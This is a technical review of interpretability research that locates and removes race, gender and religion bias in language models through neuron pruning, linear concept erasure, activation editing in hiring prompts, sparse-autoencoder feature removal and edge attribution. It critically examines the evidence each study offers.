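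Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, chose neurons by how much they respond when one word in a prompt changes. One prompt reads "A man approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed", and its partner has "woman" instead of "man". For each pair $p$, they averaged a neuron's activation over all the words of each prompt, giving $\bar a^{(1)}_p$ and $\bar a^{(2)}_p$. The score is the average size of the difference:

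$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left| \bar a^{(1)}_p - \bar a^{(2)}_p \right|$$

This measures encoding, and it ignores whether the neuron pushes the output towards the stereotype or away from it. The researchers switched off between 1 and 40 neurons in three models of up to 3 billion parameters. These are the BBQ scores for religion in English, as percentages:

| Model | Neurons switched off | Ambiguous questions | Questions with a clear answer |
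|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the smaller model, switching off five neurons lowered the score on ambiguous questions, but switching off 40 raised it above its original level. In the larger model, switching off 20 neurons changed the bias on clear questions from stereotyped to anti-stereotyped. Martra and colleagues consider this reversal their most direct evidence that the neurons affect bias.

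Some of these changes are very small in absolute terms. The religion section has 600 ambiguous questions, so the fall from 5.33% to 3.67% means the gap between the number of stereotyped and opposite answers shrank by ten, which would take only five answers switching sides. The fall from 6.00% to 1.50% would take at least 14 and is harder to dismiss.

The smaller model's text also changed in both directions. After the researchers switched off five neurons chosen for race, a police officer approaching a Black man in one passage threatened to search him instead of shooting him. Switching off the same neurons added neighbours who "started to hate them" to a story about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood.

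Across five tests of general ability, the smaller model kept an average of 99.49% of its original performance. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability run on separable circuits. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because they tested this model's ability after removing only 5 or 20 of its 131,072 neurons. Removing 20 random neurons might have done just as little harm. To show that the two are separable, an intervention would have to reliably reduce bias as well as preserve ability.

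### Strong responses with little effect

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, searched GPT-2 Small for units that respond much more to stereotyped words than to others. Using StereoSet, D'Souza divided each unit's activation on the stereotyped word by its activation on the anti-stereotyped word and, separately, on the unrelated word, then averaged the two ratios. The highest average was about 708,000. But switching off the 100 highest-scoring units of each type, one at a time, changed the likelihood of stereotyped text by an average of only 0.01% to 0.03%. Switching off a unit made the stereotyped text more likely in 41% to 51% of cases.

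The huge ratios probably come from dividing by activations close to zero. If a unit's activation is 0.7 on one word and 0.000001 on another, the ratio is 700,000, even though 0.7 may be an ordinary value. The units were also coordinates of the embeddings and of the outputs of attention heads and MLPs, rather than MLP neurons in the usual sense, and individual coordinates may mean nothing. The experiment shows how activation ratios can mislead, but it provides little evidence about whether MLP neurons cause stereotypes.

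In a second experiment, D'Souza trained a classifier on the activations of attention heads to tell stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones. It was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the most useful 5% or so of the units reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza switched off high-ranking units in the models themselves, the StereoSet stereotype score barely changed, from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama. The models' preference for stereotyped sentences evidently did not depend on the units that the classifier relied on.

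### Reversing neurons for race and ethnicity

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained a probe to recognise racial and ethnic groups from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then searched the last four MLP layers for neurons whose output to the residual stream pointed in the same direction as the probe, and kept those that promoted words related to the group. "Direct" neurons came from a probe trained on medical notes that state a patient's race, and "indirect" neurons from a probe trained on notes that only hint at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter.

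The models then had to infer a patient's race from notes that contained only hints. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made this mistake much less often, and Mistral's most common error was to label White patients as Black.

Hu and colleagues made the neurons' activations strongly negative instead of switching the neurons off. They multiplied positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, and also tried factors of 10 and 20. On the notes the models had got wrong, changing the direct neurons eliminated the most common wrong label in all three models. At a factor of 5, Qwen gave the correct answer every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral 75%. Changing the indirect neurons corrected fewer answers, and some of the original errors remained. At a factor of 20, Qwen gave an "unknown" answer 63% of the time.

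A neuron group's activity did not predict its influence. In Llama, the indirect neurons for "Asian" were active across all the notes, but changing them had less effect than changing the direct ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons can't fully explain or control the biased behaviour.

The success with the direct neurons shows that they can control the answer, but not that they caused the mistake. When Llama mislabelled White patients as Asian, its direct neurons for "Asian" had an average activation of −0.59, so on average they were already pushing against that label and are unlikely to have caused the error. The intervention made this push five times stronger, which can block the wrong answer whatever produced it. In Qwen, the corresponding neurons were about as active when the model labelled White patients correctly (6.04) as when it labelled them Asian (5.85). A fuller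 test would also check whether Asian patients still get the right label.

### Redundancy and mixed neurons

These studies disagree partly because they chose neurons by different criteria. Redundancy could also explain why changing one neuron often has no effect while changing hundreds has a large one. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a total, and the model answers "Women" whenever the total is above 3. Switching off any one of them leaves the total at 9, and the answer doesn't change until seven are off. Integrated gap gradients would give all ten a score of zero, because the method scores each neuron by the effect of changing that neuron alone. Real outputs vary more smoothly, so the scores would be small instead of zero.

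Switching off the neuron that responded most strongly to religion in Llama-3.2-1B moved the overall BBQ score on ambiguous questions by only 0.12 points, even though that neuron's own score was 32% higher than the next neuron's. Martra and colleagues infer that the rest of the circuit compensates. D'Souza similarly suggests that many units carry the same bias, and points out that a classifier could recognise stereotypes with 73% accuracy from GPT-2's word embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them.

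A simpler explanation is that the model never relied on those neurons. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to switch off larger and larger groups of them and compare the effect of each with that of a random group of the same size. If the neurons back each other up, the gap should shrink sharply once enough of them are off. If the model doesn't use them, switching them off should shrink the gap no more than switching off random neurons does.

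Mixed neurons could explain why bias sometimes rises when researchers switch off more of them. Suppose a model has a gap of 6 points between two groups. Four neurons, listed by how strongly they respond to the group, contribute +3, +2, −4 and −3 to that gap. Switching off the first reduces the gap to 3, and switching off the second as well reduces it to 1. Switching off the third then raises it to 5, and switching off the fourth raises it to 8. A score that ignores direction can't distinguish neurons that widen the gap from those that narrow it, which is how Martra and colleagues explain their own results. The signed version of integrated gap gradients avoids much of the problem by selecting neurons that push towards the stereotype.

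Neurons can also mix bias with useful information. In the two-neuron example, switching off one neuron reversed the ranking by qualification, and something similar may have caused Llama to lose ten points on the exam questions. This can happen even if most neurons have one main function, as one side in the dispute over neurons believes, because a neuron that helps a model name nationalities is useful in a geography exam but harmful when the model produces a stereotype.

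The same neuron may push towards a stereotype in one sentence and away from it in another. A signed score can hide this because it averages over the prompts the researcher chose. This may be why switching off the five neurons together made the police officer less violent but the neighbours more hostile, although different neurons could be responsible for each change.

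## Directions and learned features that carry a sensitive attribute

When many neurons each carry a little information about a sensitive attribute, a researcher can look for the pattern they form together, called a direction, instead of testing them one at a time. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and each is on average 0.2 units more active for men than for women, while its activation typically varies by 1 unit from person to person. If the neurons vary independently, guessing a person's sex from one neuron would be right about 54% of the time, and guessing from the direction given by the sum of all 100 would be right about 84% of the time.

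The simplest way to find a direction for an attribute is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's and rescale the result to length 1:

$$u = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}$$

In the example, every entry of $u$ is 0.1. The dot product $u \cdot h$ then measures how far one person's activations $h$ lie along the direction $u$.

### Erasing a direction changes the weights

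To erase the direction, subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u = (I - uu^{\top})\,h$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. After this step $u \cdot h'$ is zero for everyone. Now take any weight matrix $W$ that reads these activations:

$$W h' = W(I - uu^{\top})\,h = W' h$$

An engineer can therefore leave the activations alone and permanently replace $W$ with $W' = W(I - uu^{\top})$. In a transformer, this means changing every matrix that reads the residual stream, including those in the attention heads, the MLPs and the unembedding. Editing the weights this way is equivalent to erasing the direction from the activations, except that normalisation layers rescale the stream before each block reads it, and the scale depends partly on the component being erased.

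The two-neuron example from earlier shows what such an edit does. The neurons were $h_1 = 2q + s$ and $h_2 = q + s$, where $q$ is qualification and $s$ is the group. Among equally qualified people, the groups differ by 1 in both neurons, so $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$.

| Readout before | Score before | Readout after erasing $u$ | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | $q$ | (1, −1) | $q$ |
| (1, 0) | $2q + s$ | (0.5, −0.5) | $0.5q$ |
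| (0, 1) | $q + s$ | (−0.5, 0.5) | $-0.5q$ |

Erasing the direction does not affect the fair model, whereas switching off either neuron made it biased. The erasure also removes the influence of group membership from both unfair scores. In the last row, however, more qualified people now score lower, because the direction also carried information about qualification. Correcting this would require retraining that readout.

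The result also depends on whose activations are averaged. When group 0 had an average qualification of 3 and group 1 had 2, the overall averages differed by (−1, 0), which lies entirely along the first neuron. Erasing that direction turns the fair score $q$ into $-q - s$ and leaves the unfair readout (0, 1) unchanged. A researcher who averaged over all applicants, regardless of qualification, would damage the fair model and miss the bias in the unfair one.

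### What linear erasure guarantees

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the repeated erasure that amnesic probing later used. Before erasure, a linear classifier could perfectly separate the embeddings of single male-associated words from those of female-associated words. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing.

After erasing ten directions defined by word pairs such as "he" and "she", a linear probe could still predict gender with 80.7% accuracy. Ten rounds of the iterative method, which learns the directions it erases, reduced that to 54.4%. But the method's guarantee covers only linear probes, and a small neural network could still recover gender with 85% accuracy after all 35 rounds.

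Ravfogel and colleagues also examined how erasure changed the weights of a classifier that predicts professions from the words in a biography. The weights on gender-associated words changed 1.23 times as much as the average weight. The weights on "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed the most, but some words with no apparent connection to gender also had large weight changes.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one projection based on the group averages protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of repeated erasure, and disturbed the remaining information less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained why averages are enough by proving in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by standard training losses, if and only if every group has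 the same average activations. The group-gap formula gives the intuition, since $w \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ is zero for every readout $w$ only if the two averages are equal.

Many edits would equalise the averages, so LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the difference between the group averages, then undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that for activations already standardised in this way, the plain projection above is identical to LEACE.

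A smaller edit makes a test of reliance easier to interpret. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Elazar and colleagues had removed part-of-speech information from BERT. Twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360 dimensions but still left some of that information behind, and the damage to BERT's predictions was greatest at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its greatest effect at layer 11, so the choice of erasure method changed which layer appeared to matter most.

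A nonlinear classifier can sometimes tell two groups apart even when their average activations are equal. Suppose every woman's activation along some direction is 0, while half the men are at −1 and the other half at +1. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but two ReLU neurons in the next layer could compute the distance from zero and identify everyone's sex. Belrose and colleagues suspect that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, nobody can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations.

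### Why a gap can survive erasure

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to BERT's representations of the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The gap between the shares of women and men classified correctly, averaged across professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158.

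One likely reason is that the guarantee covers averages over everybody, while the gap compares men and women within one profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender could be unreadable across a whole dataset but still readable among nurses, and they adjusted their training to reduce this problem.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when the task and the attribute are associated, an edit that keeps any linear information about the task cannot hide the attribute from a linear probe both across the whole population and within each task outcome. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B are ill, and a feature averages 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones in both groups. Within each diagnosis, the feature contains no information about the group. Across all patients, it averages 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so a linear probe can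 use it to predict the group. Equalising these overall averages would mean destroying the feature or making it differ between the groups within a diagnosis.

He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis to detect and the presence of a chest tube as the sensitive information. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a classifier trained to detect tubes did worse overall than one that knew only the diagnosis, a result that alone would suggest complete protection. A variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy lost under LEACE and leaked about as little among patients with the same diagnosis. A hospital or employer therefore has to decide which comparison matters before it computes a direction.

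### Hiring bias in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used directions to reduce bias in hiring decisions. They gave language models real résumés of information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or White candidate and a man or a woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

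Earlier studies had found that such instructions nearly eliminate bias, and Karvonen and Marks found the same with short prompts. They then added text that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11.

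Commercial models behaved similarly. When given Meta's company description and told to answer only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for a short justification before the answer removed the gap, but adding an instruction to be highly selective brought it back. Such shifts make it hard to find a reliable debiasing instruction by trial and error.

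Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and female over male ones. The newer models in which Gao and colleagues found any gap also favoured Black candidates, though the gaps here are several times larger. Karvonen and Marks suspected that passages about diversity on Meta's careers page were responsible, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted those passages.

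The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In conditions with statistically significant gaps, the researchers searched the justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

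In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé. Both times it noted about 20 years of experience, a government and military background and an old-fashioned résumé format. It judged that the strengths outweighed the format for Williams but not for Baker. Each explanation would look reasonable on its own. Chance could explain a single pair like this, but not a gap of 10 points in one direction.

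### The affine edit, step by step

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. Their method, affine concept editing, moves every applicant's activations to a neutral point along a direction instead of to zero. They computed the directions from a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios, so applying the edit to real résumés tested whether it would transfer.

1. For each layer, average the activations over all token positions, separately for the two groups. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
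2. Subtract one from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation so that a few large coordinates do not dominate, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u$.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, $b = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move each activation $v$ to the midpoints for race and gender:

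$$v' = v - (v \cdot u_{\text{race}} - b_{\text{race}})\,u_{\text{race}} - (v \cdot u_{\text{gender}} - b_{\text{gender}})\,u_{\text{gender}}$$

The model applies the last step at every token and in every layer. For example, if men average 4 along the gender direction and women average 2, activations at 4.5 and 1.8 both move to the midpoint, 3. Setting both to 0 would also make them equal, but later layers may rarely receive that value. In early tests, setting this value to 0 worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

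The same edit can be made in the weights. For one direction $u$, applying a matrix $W$ to $v'$ gives $W(I - uu^{\top})v + b\,Wu$, so the engineer would replace $W$ with $W(I - uu^{\top})$ and add the constant $b\,Wu$ to the offset.

The edit lacks LEACE's guarantee because step 2 rescales the coordinates, so the resulting direction no longer points exactly from one group's average to the other's. Some difference between the averages remains, and a probe might still detect it. The argument for the edit is that it reduced the gaps in decisions, typically to under 1 point and always to below 2.5, including in prompts with a different company and a demand for high selectivity.

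The drawbacks varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The acceptance rates come from the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% to 79.82% | 39.7% to 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% to 75.19% | 79.6% to 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% to 76.18% | 83.1% to 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% to 69.48% | 53.5% to 67.0% |

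In the simple prompts, where the models initially had little bias, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias, but that is hard to accept for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Even if its race and gender gaps were both 12 points, the largest in the study, raising everyone to the level of the best-treated group would add only about 6 points for each, or 12 in all. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone, and it lowered its MMLU score more than any other model's.

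### Race inferred from a college

Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race by adding a line to anonymised résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White and in the same two cities.

The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit again reduced the gap to a low level, even though the researchers had computed its directions without using college names. They acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or academic focus, so the gap alone does not prove that the models inferred race. Their best evidence for that is that an edit using a race direction from unrelated data largely removed the gap.

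### An edit that did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented college and job applications. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names. Telling Gemma not to discriminate made its hiring decisions more unequal, and some stronger instructions led it to reject everyone.

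Nguyen and Tan used a method called distributed alignment search to look for a race subspace, a set of directions that carries race. The method takes the model's activations for two applicants and copies the part of the first applicant's that lies in a candidate subspace into the second's. It then checks whether the decision on the second applicant becomes what it would have been with the first applicant's name. Training adjusts the subspace to make this happen as often as possible. In Gemma, the best subspaces succeeded in about 85% of cases. They had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the 2,048 in the model's residual stream.

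The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. They measured bias by how much decisions on the same application varied with race, on a scale from 0 to 50. In Gemma, the score fell 57% for admissions, from 13.54 to 5.75, and 38% for hiring, from 8.55 to 5.31. Erasing the subspace lowered the admissions score further, to 2.60. The hiring score fell to 0, but only because the model rejected every applicant.

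The admissions subspace transferred fairly well to hiring, where averaging within it lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. It failed when the same admissions information appeared as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. In that format, averaging cut the model's acceptance rate from about 41% to about 4%. When the prompt stated each applicant's race, averaging within the subspace reduced bias, but averaging the layer's whole representation worked about as well. Transfer was even worse in LLaMA.

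The two studies differ in too many ways to say why one edit transferred and the other did not. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited one direction per attribute at every layer and token. Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions in one layer at the last token. They also trained their subspace to change particular answers, while Karvonen and Marks found their directions just by comparing averages. A subspace trained on one format may include directions that control the answer in that format and have little to do with race.

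### Features learned without labels

All these methods start from an attribute that the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told what to look for. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\,v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active on any one word. If the superposition hypothesis is right and networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions, a dictionary like this might separate them. People then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely.

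Removing a feature means subtracting $f_i v_i$, which has no effect when the feature is inactive. Erasing a group direction changes every activation with any component along it, so features may allow narrower edits if the dictionary is accurate. The dictionaries in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, but still left 1% to 15% of the variation unexplained.

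### Removing gender features by hand

Marks and colleagues used these features in a method they call SHIFT. They built a training set of biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every answer right by using gender alone. The task was to make the classifier use profession instead, without showing it a male nurse or a female professor.

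Researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, then estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's accuracy. They used these estimates to narrow the set to 67 features. They inspected each one without further labels and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They then set those 55 to zero.

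The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Agreement with gender" is the percentage of the classifier's answers that match those from sorting people by gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
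| Same, then retrained on the biased set | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept-based classifier | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept-based classifier uses only how closely a biography matches a list of named concepts. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with the balanced labels, and after retraining, the classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. Human judgement therefore has an advantage over Kirichenko and colleagues' method of retraining the readout, which requires balanced examples.

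Neurons did much worse than features, and the researchers found almost none of them interpretable. But they also counted single coordinates of the residual stream as neurons, so the comparison is weaker evidence about MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues later found that MLP neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features.

### A simple list of words does as well

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task was too easy to show that sparse autoencoders are useful. Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding, before any layer had processed the text, so they could reflect little more than individual words. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed.

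If the features mostly detect words such as "she" and "Mr.", one could delete those words instead. A classifier trained on the biased set without gendered pronouns and titles reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group, as good as SHIFT with retraining. This classifier used an earlier layer of the model than Marks and colleagues did. Deleting the words gave 86.5% at their layer and 92.7% with another model's embeddings.

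The critics say that SHIFT may still be a useful method, but that this test cannot show its value. Inspecting features could reveal a shortcut nobody had suspected, whereas deleting words requires someone to know in advance that gender is the shortcut. Choosing between two professions is also easier than choosing among all the occupations in *Bias in Bios*, where deleting names and pronouns left significant gaps.

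Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test for autoencoders, with a language model in place of the human judge. The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

$$S = \frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{original accuracy}}{\text{accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data} - \text{original accuracy}}$$

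For the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the score is $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 0.86. The model judge's ratings matched human labels only moderately well, and the judge often classed a feature as unrelated to a concept when it was related. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that the test assumes human concepts, which may not match how the model represents things. An autoencoder could score well by separating "gender" from "profession" even if the model combines them. The score also doesn't show whether removing stereotypes would preserve the model's ability to recognise a group, which *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) examines.

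Karvonen and Marks also tried using autoencoder features to predict bias before it appeared. Models seemed to become more biased in realistic prompts when more of the features that influenced their decisions in simple prompts represented race or gender. When the models wrote out their reasoning, these features were easier to find by looking about 70% of the way through the layers than by working back from the final answer. That would fit a model that represents race but leaves it out of its stated reasons. Karvonen and Marks call these results exploratory. They tested few models, had many choices in the analysis, and got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

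### What a successful edit proves

An edit can change a model's behaviour without revealing how the model normally produces it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they used probes to pick the 16 heads that best distinguished true from false answers. They then shifted each head's activations by the average difference between its activations on true and false answers. This made the model more truthful, while the same edit at random heads mostly had no effect, which seems to show that truthfulness sits in the chosen heads.

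Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads worked about as well as retraining the model's attention outputs in every layer, but editing random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 heads tested individually, five were as effective as the full retraining, and none of those five had scored well on the probe. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the related point that changing behaviour by editing a component does not show that the component was necessary or the best place to edit.

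In the last layer, simple arithmetic separates controlling an output from causing a gap. With a readout $w$, the part of the average gap that passes along a direction $u$ is

$$(w \cdot u) \times \big(u \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\big)$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to the direction, and pushing activations along $u$ tests only that. The second is how far apart the groups are along the direction, which a probe detects. If men and women do not differ along a direction, it contributes nothing to the gap, even if it completely controls the score. Erasing the direction removes the product of both factors, so it tests reliance better than pushing or probing does.

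But more than one direction can close the same gap when erased. The unfair readout (1, 0) gives the score $2q + s$. Erasing $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves $0.5q$, which still ranks people by qualification. Erasing (1, 0), the readout's own direction, leaves everyone with a score of zero. Both eliminate the gap, but the second does so by no longer distinguishing between people, much as Gemma did when it rejected every job applicant. A smaller gap is therefore informative only if the model can still tell good applications from bad ones.

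This objection is fairly weak against Karvonen and Marks's edit. They did not train their directions to change hiring decisions, so they had less freedom to find an edit that works for the wrong reason. In three of the four models, general ability barely changed or fell by about a point. Stable exam scores and acceptance rates do not prove that a model still picks the right candidates, though. Comparing its decisions with independent ratings of the résumés would test that directly. The objection is stronger against Nguyen and Tan's subspaces, because training chose hundreds of dimensions for their effect on the answer. When they transferred the subspace to the bulleted format, it was no better than a random one at reproducing the effect of a name change on decisions.

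The college test is the best evidence that Karvonen and Marks found something the models use more generally. A direction computed without college names would be unlikely to close a gap caused by those names unless they affected the activations in a similar way to the cues used to compute it. But this doesn't show that the direction is a single unit inside the model. Ten separate features could respond to different signs of race, each adding a little to the score. The difference between the group averages would combine all ten into one direction, and erasing that direction could close the average gap even if no neuron or weight in the model computed the combination.

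## Whether located bias stays in place and separates from useful knowledge

Saying that a bias "lives" in some part of a model suggests that switching off the part changes the output, and also that the bias is stable and separable. It is stable if a search with other prompts, another method or a retrained copy of the model finds it in the same part. It is separable if an engineer can change that part without harming legitimate abilities, such as writing grammatical sentences or recognising which group a name is common in. A lasting repair needs both properties, because developers keep retraining their models and a fairer model is of little use if it can no longer perform its task.

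### Scoring the connections between components

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) and *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on edges instead of neurons. An edge is the connection from one component, such as an attention head or an MLP block, to a later one. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can replace only what one head contributes to one later block.

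GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, too many to test one at a time, so both studies used edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of all of them together. It needs an original prompt and an altered one. For an edge from component $a$ to component $b$, the score is

$$\left| \nabla_b L \cdot (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}}) \right|$$

The bracket is the difference in $a$'s output between the two prompts, and $\nabla_b L$ is how the bias measure $L$ responds to a small change at $b$. The score is a straight-line estimate, so it can be wrong when the two prompts produce very different activations.

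Prama and colleagues studied "us versus them" bias, the tendency to write more positively after "we" than after "they". Their 660 prompts combine 165 group names with four templates, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They measured bias as the probability of happy words among the most likely next words, minus the probability of unhappy ones. In the main experiment, the altered prompt replaces "liberals" with "abc" but keeps "we", so the highest-scoring edges are those that respond to the group's name. These may not be the edges that respond to "we" rather than "they".

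It is also unclear how much bias there was in the next word. In all four models, the baseline scores are higher for the "they" prompts than for the "we" prompts, which is the opposite of the expected bias unless the researchers reversed the sign for "they". The bias does appear when the models write 30 tokens. In all four, the text was more positive for the "we" prompts than for the "they" prompts, by 0.057 to 0.108 on the study's sentiment scale.

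Prama and colleagues tested whether a few edges were enough to reproduce the signal by keeping only the 30 highest-scoring ones. In the main setting, the reduced model's score differed from the full model's by 61% to 86%. The reduced model probably scored lower, in which case the 30 edges reproduced 14% to 39% of the signal, which the researchers call "a substantial portion". They also report that removing the top 5% of edges lowers the attribution score by 90% or more in several cases, but that score is the method's own estimate of importance. When they patched the top 5% in GPT-2 Small and measured the bias directly, it fell by 5.7%.

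Chandna and colleagues had to remove the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and the top 60% in GPT-2 Large, to cut their bias measure by more than 90%. These figures only weakly support their description of the bias as localised in "a few edges".

### What moves the important edges

A simple measure of stability is the share of edges that two searches have in common. If each search produces a list of its top $K$ edges, $E_1$ and $E_2$, the overlap is

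$$\frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{K}$$

Prama and colleagues' 300-edge lists for "we" and "they" prompts overlapped by 76% in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 7B and 33% in Llama-3 8B. Two random lists would share less than 1%, so even the lowest overlap is well above chance.

They then trained each model further on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the prompts. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its "we" list and 88% of its "they" list. GPT-2 Large kept 10% of its "they" list, Llama-2 kept 2% of its "we" list, and Llama-3 kept about half of each. An engineer who had mapped the "we" edges in Llama-2 would have had to map them again after this training, even though it was not meant to affect bias.

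After training meant to reduce the bias, 98% of the edges on each GPT-2 Small list remained. What those edges carry may still have changed, because the overlap measures only which edges rank highest. In Llama-3, by contrast, none of the edges on the "we" list remained, although 84% of those on the combined list for both kinds of prompt did. Those two figures are hard to reconcile unless the "they" edges dominate the combined list.

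The results probably overstate how much the larger models change. Three hundred edges are 0.9% of the total in GPT-2 Small but about 0.06% in the Llama models, so the cut-off is far stricter there, and a small change in scores could push many edges off the list. The comparison with random lists doesn't address this. A better baseline would come from running the same search twice on one unchanged model, with half the prompts each time, and measuring how much the lists differ.

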